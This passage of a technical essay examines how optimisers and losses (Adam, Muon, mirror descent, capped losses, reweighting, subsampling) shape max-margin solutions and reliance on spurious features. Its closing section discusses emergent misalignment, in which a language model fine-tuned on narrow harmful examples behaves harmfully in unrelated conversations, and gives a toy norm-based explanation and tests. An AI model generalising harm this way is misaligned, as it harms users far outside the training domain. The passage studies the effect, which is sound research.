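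All three classifiers still work after the plain flip, but in the original units all three norms give the weights $(1/3, 1/3)$, which fail. In this dataset, all three classifiers work after the flip if the spurious feature's size is below 1 and fail if it is above 1, so the outcome of this shift depends on the units and not on the norm. The norm matters if the feature also grows at test time, because then only the $\ell_\infty$ classifier fails.

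Changing a feature's units is equivalent to changing the norm. If the second feature is divided by 10, minimising the $\ell_2$ norm on the rescaled data is the same as minimising $w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ on the original data. So dividing each input feature by its standard deviation, a routine step before training, amounts to choosing a norm.

Which norm works best depends on whether the invariant evidence sits in one feature or in many, and $\ell_\infty$ can work best when there are many. Suppose the spurious feature has size 1 and the invariant evidence is spread over ten features of size 0.2, so that every training example lies at $y(1, 0.2, \dots, 0.2)$. The $\ell_\infty$ solution gives all eleven features a weight of $1/3$. When the spurious feature flips sign, its margin is $(-1 + 2)/3 = 1/3$, so it still classifies the example correctly. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ solutions both fail, with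 margins of about −0.43 and −1.

### How an optimiser selects a norm

The norm used to measure a change in the weights determines which training step of a fixed size lowers the loss most. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the best step follows the negative gradient. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every weight can move by the full amount at once, so the best step moves them all equally far, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient. On separable data and with suitable step sizes, each rule drives a linear classifier towards the largest margin in the norm it uses.

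Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers in deep learning, behaves much like the $\ell_\infty$ rule. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. While the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1 for every weight, whatever the gradient's size. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam brings a linear classifier to the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin if it computes each gradient on the whole training set and its step sizes shrink towards zero slowly enough.

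Adam also approaches its largest margin much faster than gradient descent does, because its steps don't shrink along with the gradient. With a good choice of step sizes, the gap to the largest margin after $t$ steps falls roughly as $t^{-1/3}$ or faster. Halving the gap at that rate takes about eight times as many steps, whereas halving it with gradient descent means squaring the number of steps. The objection that real training stops far short of the limit is therefore weaker for Adam.

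### Adam's two limits

An earlier paper, *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020), had connected optimisers of Adam's type with the $\ell_2$ margin instead. The disagreement comes from a small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, which Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Leaving out the averaging, a weight with gradient $g$ moves in proportion to

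$$\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}.$$

Adam divides each gradient $g$ by roughly $|g| + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The result is close to 1 or −1 when $|g|$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, and close to $g/\epsilon$ when it is much smaller. As the loss goes to zero, every gradient eventually drops below $\epsilon$, and Adam turns into gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the results showing Adam maximises the $\ell_2$ margin depend on this final stage. They set $\epsilon$ to zero, arguing that people seldom run Adam for long enough to reach that stage.

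*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows how long the change takes when the step sizes fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$, but the classifier is still close to the $\ell_\infty$ solution then. Reaching an $\ell_2$ margin that no $\ell_\infty$ solution has takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. It takes this long because the weights have already grown to a size of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ when the updates change, and the later steps are so small that the distance they cover grows only logarithmically.

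In their simulations, on eight synthetic datasets with 64 examples and 128 features, the updates at the smallest $\epsilon$ came within about 6% of the gradient direction, but about 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained. Inspecting the updates can therefore easily mislead someone about the classifier.

Fan and Szepesvári add that the late change can improve or worsen performance on new data, and the toy datasets above show how this could happen under shift. Moving from the $\ell_\infty$ to the $\ell_2$ solution keeps the classifier correct after the tenfold flip in the two-feature dataset, but makes it fail in the eleven-feature dataset.

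The norm can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the $\ell_2$ solution when it uses one example per step, even without $\epsilon$. On general data, a simplified version of one-example Adam maximises the margin in a norm that depends on the training examples. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, maximises the $\ell_\infty$ margin at any batch size.

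Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that if AdamW's weights converge, they converge to a KKT point of minimising the loss subject to a limit on the size of the largest weight. The $\ell_\infty$ norm therefore still plays some role under weight decay, although the weights no longer grow without bound.

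### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, a newer, prominent alternative to the Adam optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. In idealised form, it sets all the non-zero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1. This is the best step when the size of the change is measured in the spectral norm. In 2025, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved that the method maximises the spectral-norm margin of a linear classifier.

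The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so a matrix can use many directions at full strength without having a larger norm than if it used one. The nuclear norm, which was used to explain how a model infers that Bob speaks French, is the sum of the singular values, so each extra direction increases it. In that example's two-by-two table, the nuclear norm is smallest at $g = 1$, whereas the spectral norm is smallest at $g = -1$, where the model would disfavour French for Bob. The choice of norm can therefore change even the sign of an inference. This calculation covers only the small table and doesn't predict what Muon would do on the full task, where other constraints may determine the largest singular value and Muon would train two factors.

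*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares idealised Muon with gradient descent on matrix inputs. Each input contains a class signal and a noise term unique to that example. Some training labels are wrong, so a classifier that fits them all has to memorise noise. The researchers call the noise terms shortcuts, but unlike the spurious features discussed so far, these terms don't predict the label even in training.

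In one simulation with 100 training examples, all the noise terms shared a direction on one side of the matrix. Idealised Muon was nearly perfect on new examples, while gradient descent stayed close to chance. When the noise terms pointed in many directions, with everything else unchanged, gradient descent did substantially better than Muon. Muon gives every direction it uses for memorising the same strength. Memorising noise that shares a direction takes up only one singular value, but memorising dispersed noise takes up as many as there are training examples, so the signal gets very little weight in comparison.

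The training and test inputs came from the same distribution, and the test labels differed only in having no errors, so the paper doesn't test the kind of shift at issue here. But it raises two difficulties for margin explanations in general. First, the spectral max-margin problem can have many solutions, only some of which contain the signal, so knowing the norm isn't enough to predict the classifier. Braun and colleagues had to follow the course of training to find which solution it reaches. Second, they proved that a single step of idealised Muon can produce a classifier that fits every training label and still does well on new examples, while further training towards the maximum margin makes it do substantially worse on them.

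Several other recent papers report benefits from Muon, including more robust features. According to Braun and colleagues, the theoretical work among them mostly attributes these benefits to faster or more even learning of different components, rather than to a bias toward a different final solution.

### Mirror descent on attention

*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) proved that one can choose the norm directly for attention. Its optimiser raises the absolute value of each weight to the power $p-1$, keeping the sign, then takes the gradient step and reverses the transformation. At $p = 2$ this is ordinary gradient descent. At $p = 1.1$, reversing the transformation means raising to the tenth power, so weights that are already large grow and the rest stay near zero. The local convergence theorem for gradient descent also holds for this optimiser,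 with the margin measured in the $\ell_p$ norm, which is built from the $p$-th powers of the weights.

The choice of $p$ can determine how attention treats an unfamiliar token. In the three-token example, the max-margin solution for selecting C is close to $(0, 1)$ at $p = 1.1$, about $(-0.10, 0.99)$ at $p = 2$ and about $(-0.31, 0.97)$ at $p = 3$. All three give C a logit of 1, but they give a new token at $(-4, 0)$ logits of about 0, 0.40 and 1.23 respectively. As the weights grow, attention stays on C at $p = 1.1$ and $p = 2$ but moves to the new token at $p = 3$. A new token somewhere else could favour $p = 3$, so this isn't an argument for small $p$.

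Julistiono and colleagues trained transformers to classify film reviews and got the best accuracy with $p = 1.1$, at 83.4% to 83.7% across three model sizes, compared with 81.1% to 82.2% for gradient descent. They attribute this to sparser weights and better token selection. But $p = 3$ also beat gradient descent on two of the three sizes, which sparsity can't easily explain. The evidence on token selection is limited. It consists largely of short sentences written by a language model, and $p = 1.1$ selected better in three of the five examples they display. On CIFAR-10, Adam and every value of $p$ they tried reached about 82%. These experiments used ordinary test data, so they don't show whether the norm matters under distribution shift.

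### Adam and gradient descent with spurious features

In the most direct test, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025, *The Rich and the Simple*) trained the same networks with Adam and with SGD on data with spurious features.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped at test time: accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit-and-photograph images: worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
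| The same, after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Strings of bits with a simple spurious feature: accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two image and two text. So the choice of optimiser clearly affects reliance on spurious features, but the size of the benefit varies. On the digit-and-photograph images, where the digit matched the label in 95% of training examples, the network trained with Adam still misclassified about six in seven images in its worst group.

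It's less clear that the norm is responsible. Vasudeva and colleagues credit richer features, and support this with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. Their data form two positive clusters and one negative cluster, laid out like the points in Shah and colleagues' theorem. Gradient descent again learns a straight boundary that uses only the first feature, although a bent one would be better. Adam without averaging learns a bent boundary that uses both features, because it moves both features' weights equally far, even when the second weight's gradient is much smaller.

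The same contrast follows from the norms. With the clusters shrunk to points, one of their settings puts the positive examples at $(0.75, 1)$ and $(0.75, -1)$ and the negative ones at $(-1.25, 0)$. A hidden unit with weights $(1, 0)$ adds 0.75 to the score of each positive point. A unit with weights $(1, 1)$ adds 1.75 to one of them and nothing to the other, an average of 0.875. The largest weight is 1 in both cases, so the $\ell_\infty$ norm favours a mixture of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ units, which bends the boundary. The $\ell_2$ norm of $(1, 1)$ is 1.41, which reduces its average to 0.62 per unit of norm, so the $\ell_2$ norm favours $(1, 0)$ and a straight boundary.

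This agreement is encouraging for a margin account, but the theorem doesn't involve margins. Its proof follows the updates directly and uses a linear loss, which lacks the exponential tail that produces max-margin solutions. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the norm either, because changing the optimiser also changes how fast the network learns each feature. The reported comparisons also don't include a check of the trained weights against an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ max-margin solution.

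The ranking may not hold for other shifts. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues in which Adam was either more robust or less robust than gradient descent, depending on whether the noise affected the high or the low frequencies of the data.

### Whether the norm is fixed in advance

A critic can argue that the margin account doesn't explain the coloured-patch result if the norm is chosen after seeing that result. The $\ell_\infty$ norm explains why Adam did better, because the patch covers four pixels and the digit covers many, as in the dataset with eleven features. But if Adam had done worse, the two-feature dataset would have explained that just as well.

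A defender of the margin explanation would answer that the norm follows from the architecture and the optimiser, which are both known before training starts, so nobody has to choose it.

This answer holds for linear classifiers if one also states $\epsilon$, the batch size, the scaling of the inputs and the length of training. Adam run on one example at a time is an awkward case because its norm depends on the training data, but one can still calculate that norm without the test results.

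Deep networks are a harder case because they learn their own features, and a hidden layer that shrinks a spurious feature tenfold can turn failure into success. The defender can reply that the theorems for homogeneous networks include every layer's weights in the norm, so the scale of the features is part of the solution rather than a free choice. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* supports this with a condition that applies to any optimiser. If the loss tends to zero and the weights align with the direction of the best step for some norm, then any limiting direction with a positive margin is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for that norm.

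However, this leaves open which of the many possible KKT points training reaches, and these can have different features at different scales. Normalisation layers add to the problem because they rescale features regardless of the size of the weights before them. The critic's charge therefore holds for most deep networks at present, though not for linear models.

A prediction made in advance would partly answer it. The toy datasets suggest that Adam should beat gradient descent when the invariant evidence is spread over many weak features and the spurious evidence concentrated in one strong feature, and that it should lose when these roles are swapped. An experimenter could build both versions of the dataset from the same images and write down the expected winner on each before training either network.

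## What happens on shifted data when the margin is changed or measured

Changing the optimiser tests the margin account only indirectly, because it changes much else besides the margin. Researchers have intervened more directly by using losses that stop rewarding larger margins, removing training examples that constrain the margin, and training networks to a margin chosen in advance. The last method controls the margin most tightly, but has so far been tested only on ordinary, unshifted test data.

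### Losses that cap the margin

The logistic loss always rewards a larger margin. Puli and colleagues, who blame the max-margin solution for shortcut learning, replaced it with four losses that fall until an example reaches a certain margin and then rise. Training therefore pulls all the margins towards the same value. One of these losses, spectral decoupling, comes from earlier work by Pezeshki and colleagues. It penalises the square of the model's output $f(x)$:

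$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right) + \lambda f(x)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. A second loss follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin $u$, then assigns a margin of $u + a$ the same loss as $u - a$. The other two penalise large outputs more gently or shrink large margins before applying the logistic loss.

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on three standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In CivilComments, it must recognise toxic comments, which are correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature.

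| Benchmark | Standard loss, tuned with group labels | Four capped losses, tuned with group labels | Standard loss, tuned without | Four capped losses, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The group labels show which examples break the spurious correlation. None of these models used the labels in training, but for the first two columns of results, the researchers used them to choose each model's settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For the last two columns, the researchers used average accuracy over the classes instead.

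Every capped loss beat the standard loss on every benchmark, but each figure is an average over only two runs. With group labels, the standard loss on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, which is larger than the gain from three of the four capped losses. The evidence is clearest on CivilComments, where the standard deviation was 0.4 points and the smallest gain was 7.7.

The capped losses also depended less on group labels than Just Train Twice did. That method trains one model to find the examples that break the correlation, then trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Without group labels, Just Train Twice reached 53.3% on CelebA and 53.4% on CivilComments, below the standard loss on both.

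### Other reasons the losses might help

Some of the gain may come from a better balance between classes rather than from the margin. The benchmarks contain more examples of some classes than of others, so Puli and colleagues gave the capped losses, but not the standard loss, separate settings for each class.

Ordinary training settings also had a large effect on CelebA, where changing the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of the standard loss by more than 20 points, more than any gain in the table. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the margin too, arguing that high values of both settings make training unstable enough to stop margins from growing. Their best model with the standard loss came from the 13th pass through the data and had a loss of about 0.4, equivalent to a margin of about 0.7, both on examples that fit the shortcut and on those that don't. This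 fits their explanation, but a model stopped that early has also had less time to memorise the exceptions. In their linear data model, an $\ell_2$ penalty did not remove the reliance on the shortcut.

A more basic problem is that a capped loss can help even when the max-margin solution is good. On the four-point dataset with a 99% correlation, training with the exponential loss takes until $t > 10^{20}$ to bring the spurious feature's weight below 5% of the invariant feature's, while spectral decoupling with $\lambda = 0.1$ does so by $t \approx 300$. With spectral decoupling, all four points reach their lowest loss at the weights $(1.18, 0)$, so the size of the majority doesn't affect where training ends, and the gradient on the minority stays large enough for training to reach those weights.

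Better worst-group accuracy could therefore mean either that the max-margin solution was harmful or that it was harmless but standard training had stopped too far from it. Training longer with the standard loss would help to distinguish these explanations, since worst-group accuracy should fall if the first is correct and rise if the second is.

Pezeshki and colleagues derived spectral decoupling from another explanation. They argued that once a network has learned one feature well enough to fit its examples, the gradient becomes too small for it to learn the others. Puli and colleagues replied that spectral decoupling still works in their linear model, which violates an assumption of that theory. This is a fair objection to the theory as a general account, but it doesn't rule out the same process in image networks.

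It's also unclear how the capped losses affect the normalised margin used in the theorems, which is the margin divided by the size of the weights. The normalised margin can still grow when the output is capped, because the weights can shrink while the output stays the same. The benchmarks report only accuracies and loss curves, so they are better evidence that more equal outputs help than for any claim about normalised margins.

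### What a capped loss converges to

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) later developed a theory of these losses in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. They analysed linear classifiers whose loss includes a convex penalty on the output score. One common example is label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the correct answer. In their simulations, they penalise the square of the score, which makes their loss equivalent to spectral decoupling.

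They show that training then clusters the margins around a finite target instead of increasing them without limit. When the classifier can't make all the margins equal, it minimises their standard deviation relative to their mean. The resulting weights point in the direction

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $yx$, the inputs multiplied by their labels. This is a classical classifier called Fisher's linear discriminant. The result is exact for Gaussian data, and for any data if the loss is quadratic and there are more examples than features.

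Beck and colleagues' formula indicates when a capped loss would help with a spurious feature, although their analysis doesn't include one. Suppose the invariant feature equals the label plus independent noise of variance $v$, and the spurious feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The mean of $yx$ is $(1, 0.8)$ and the variances of its components are $v$ and 0.36, so the formula gives weights proportional to $(1/v,\ 2.2)$.

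With no noise, all the weight goes to the invariant feature, in agreement with Puli and colleagues' theorem on equal margins. Once the noise level $v$ exceeds 0.45, the spurious feature gets more weight than the invariant one. At $v = 1$, the classifier is right on only about 11% of examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label. Capping the margin therefore protects against the shortcut only if the invariant feature has little enough noise.

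Beck and colleagues also found that the penalty halves the amount of data a classifier needs to find a noiseless signal among noise features, from about two examples per feature to about one. The max-margin classifier ignores the noise only when the noise features can't separate the examples by themselves, and for random noise this requires about two examples per feature. A classifier with equal margins on all examples ignores the noise once there are more examples than features, because each example gives one equation that the feature weights must satisfy. In Puli and colleagues' simulation, the standard loss failed even with more than three examples per feature, because the classifier needed the noise features to fit only the hundred or so examples that the shortcut got wrong.

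### Giving some examples more weight

The standard correction for a known distribution shift is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by how much more likely the example is in the test distribution than in the training distribution. If the test data contain more waterbirds on land, the few such pictures in the training set get more weight. Max-margin theory predicts that on separable data this eventually makes no difference. Multiplying $e^{-m}$ by $c$ is the same as reducing the margin $m$ by $\log c$, so a weight of 256 reduces it by about 5.5. This reduction matters early in training but becomes negligible as the margins grow.

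Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports this pattern in deep networks. Weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded. For most weight ratios up to 256 to 1, they couldn't distinguish the result from that of unweighted training after enough passes through the data. An $\ell_2$ penalty restored some of the effect, which also fits the theory because the penalty keeps margins finite. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it.

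They called the result surprising, although Soudry and colleagues' theorem already implied it for linear classifiers. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained it formally using gradient descent's bias towards large margins.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch of examples, also partly restored the effect of weighting. The simple argument about $\log c$ is not enough to explain this. The survey adds that when training stops after finitely many steps, the benefit of weighting depends on both how it changes the margin and how well it matches the two distributions.

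With a capped loss, weighting should have a lasting effect. In the example with Fisher's discriminant, giving both groups equal total weight reduces the mean of $y$ times the spurious feature from 0.8 to 0. The classifier then ignores the spurious feature, no matter how noisy the invariant one is. Weighting loses its effect in the limit because of the logistic loss's tail, so repeating Byrd and Lipton's experiments with a capped loss could test this part of the theory.

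### Removing examples

Removing majority examples also balances the groups, but it can change the max-margin solution because it removes constraints. Removing duplicates doesn't change the solution, so removal matters when the majority examples differ from one another and some are hard to fit.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain this in terms of memorisation. In their linear model, the invariant feature is noisy, the spurious feature is much less noisy, and many extra noise features let the classifier memorise individual examples. The squared norm of the weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples memorised. A classifier that uses the spurious feature must memorise the minority examples, whereas one that uses the invariant feature must memorise a fixed share of all examples.

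Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority, and the invariant feature is too noisy to fit a third of the full set. A classifier that uses the invariant feature has to memorise about 3,300 examples, compared with 100 for one that uses the spurious feature, so the spurious feature gives the smaller norm. If we keep all the minority examples but only 100 from the majority, the numbers become about 67 and 100, and the invariant feature gives the smaller norm. Giving the minority more weight instead would leave the numbers at about 3,300 and 100.

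Sagawa and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group if at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the noise features meet certain conditions. Without noise features, a classifier trained on the same kind of data with reweighting can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

The prediction was tested on CelebA with small and large image networks. With reweighting, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average accuracy was better. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

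On Waterbirds, reweighted models that fitted all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, compared with 26.6% for the best smaller model. Training on a balanced subset again gave large models a low worst-group error. The max-margin theorem applies more directly to this experiment than to the CelebA one because the researchers trained only a linear classifier on fixed features.

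This is some of the best evidence that the max-margin solution matters under distribution shift. Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, so the majority's greater influence on the gradient can't explain why their results differ so much. As the theory predicts, only subsampling had a lasting effect in the experiments. The theory also fits two controls on synthetic data, where larger models no longer had higher worst-group error when the groups were the same size from the start, or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

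Puli and colleagues object that in Sagawa and colleagues' setting, even the best possible predictor for the training distribution would use the spurious feature, because the invariant feature is noisy. That's true of the original data, but once the groups have equal weight, the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label, and the large reweighted models still relied on it.

The experiments don't show that the $\ell_2$ norm in particular is responsible, because any training procedure biased towards memorising as few examples as possible would give similar results.

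### Networks trained to a chosen margin

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, controlled the margin itself. They scaled all the inputs to the same length and trained networks on the squared loss

$$\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \alpha y_i\right)^2,$$

rescaling each layer's weights to a fixed Frobenius norm after every step. If the loss reaches zero, every training example has a margin of exactly $\alpha$ and the weights have a known size, so the experimenter has set the normalised margin.

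A large margin does not guarantee good generalisation. Farhang and colleagues trained two networks to nearly the same margin on the same 500 handwritten digits, but the second also had to fit 1,000 digits with random labels. The first network classified 81% of test digits correctly, and the second only 35%.

In another experiment, they made a network fit random labels with larger margins than a second network had on true labels. They measured these margins relative to a quantity based on the layers' spectral norms, which earlier researchers had proposed as a predictor of generalisation. The network with the larger margins scored 10% on test digits, no better than chance, while the other scored 81%.

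These are extreme cases, since ordinary training sets don't contain twice as many random labels as correct ones. When Farhang and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 correctly labelled digits, test accuracy rose with the normalised margin. Whether they changed the margin directly or through the size of the starting weights, the accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' norms.

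They explain both results with a model of very wide networks. Among networks that fit the training data with margin $\gamma$, the output on a test input is Gaussian, with mean $\gamma C_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma^L\sqrt{C_2}$. Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\sigma$ sets the size of their weights, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the data but not on the margin. The probability that a network classifies the input correctly is therefore

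$$\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^L} \cdot \frac{y\,C_1}{\sqrt{C_2}}\right).$$

A larger normalised margin $\gamma/\sigma^L$ makes the random part of the output less important. Averaging 100 networks should have the same effect as a tenfold increase in the margin, because it divides the standard deviation of the random part by 10. Farhang and colleagues confirmed in experiments that averaging many small-margin networks could match the accuracy of a single large-margin one.

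All their tests used ordinary test images, but the formula can also be applied to shifted data. Suppose the expression inside $\Phi$ is 0.5 for some input, so that 69% of networks get it right. Increasing the margin fourfold raises this to 98%. If a shortcut has given $C_1$ the wrong sign, the same increase reduces the share of correct networks from 31% to 2%. In this model, a larger margin makes networks agree more, whether or not they are right. An experimenter could check this by applying the same training method to digits whose colour is spuriously correlated with their label, then reversing the correlation at test time.

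### Predicting accuracy on new domains

If the margin explains performance under distribution shift, measuring it should help predict which models will do well. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) compared many possible predictors of this performance on about 12,000 image classifiers. Each classifier was trained on some domains and tested on another. In one dataset, for example, the training digits were rotated by 30 to 75 degrees and the test digits were upright. The other two datasets contained images from several sources.

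The main comparison doesn't include a training margin, but some of its measures are related to one. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the error on the new domain. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the models in exactly the order of their error.

| Measure | Rank correlation with error on the new domain |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty of predictions on the new domain | 0.734 |
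| Error on held-out data from the training domains | 0.712 |
| Sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input | 0.420 |
| Path norm, a measure of the size of the weights | 0.390 |
| How easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart | 0.151 |

The best single predictor, the entropy of the model's predictions, measures uncertainty and behaves like a margin calculated without the label. For a two-class model, entropy is 0.69 when the score is zero and falls to 0.19 when the score is 3 in either direction. But calculating it requires inputs from the new domain, so it can't predict failure in advance. It did better than ordinary validation error only on rotated digits, and slightly worse on the other two datasets.

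Sensitivity to small changes matters because the margin divided by it estimates the distance to the boundary. The correlation for sensitivity was 0.83 on rotated digits but about zero on the other two datasets, possibly because rotating a digit is more like a small displacement than changing the source of an image is. The path norm added nothing to what the validation error predicted.

Vedantam and colleagues mainly tested a classical theory that bounds the error on a new domain by the error on the old one plus a measure of the distance between them. They found that this distance predicted little by itself, because a model can work well on a new domain even when that domain is easy to tell from the old one. Adding a normalised training margin to their comparison would be straightforward. To be useful, the margin would have to predict error on the new domain better than validation error does,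 since models with the same validation error often performed very differently there.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In a less familiar kind of shift, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, can behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. The training examples don't require this, since a model that behaved harmfully only in the narrow domain would fit them equally well. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, studies this finding and mentions a survey of experts, conducted before the finding was published, which showed that it was highly unexpected.

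A norm-based explanation would be that the broad change in behaviour requires a smaller change to the weights. Suppose we fine-tune a model to give harmful medical advice. One of its features has size 2 in every conversation, and another has size 1 in medical conversations and 0 elsewhere. Before fine-tuning, the model gives harmful answers a score of −3 everywhere, and the training examples require a score of at least 1. The change in the two weights must then satisfy

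$$2a + b \ge 4.$$

The smallest such change is $(1.6, 0.8)$, with a norm of 1.79. It raises the score outside medicine from −3 to 0.2, so the model becomes harmful everywhere. Changing only the medical weight would require a change of $(0, 4)$, with a norm of 4.

The result depends on where the model starts. With an initial score of −5, the smallest change is $(2.4, 1.2)$, which leaves the score outside medicine at −0.2, so the harmful behaviour stays within the medical domain. The argument therefore concerns the shortest distance from the pre-trained weights that achieves a given margin. The max-margin theorems also concern the smallest norm that achieves a given margin, but they measure it from zero and describe a limit in which the starting weights no longer matter.

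One could test this explanation by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same harmful examples and harmless answers on other subjects, so that only the narrow solution fits. If the explanation is right, the second copy should need a larger weight change to reach the same loss on the harmful examples. In the toy model with an initial score of −3, requiring a score of −1 or lower outside medicine raises the norm from 1.79 to 2.24. A stronger test would discourage the broad change, for example by penalising changes to the weights that all conversations share, and check whether the harmful behaviour then stays within the training domain.
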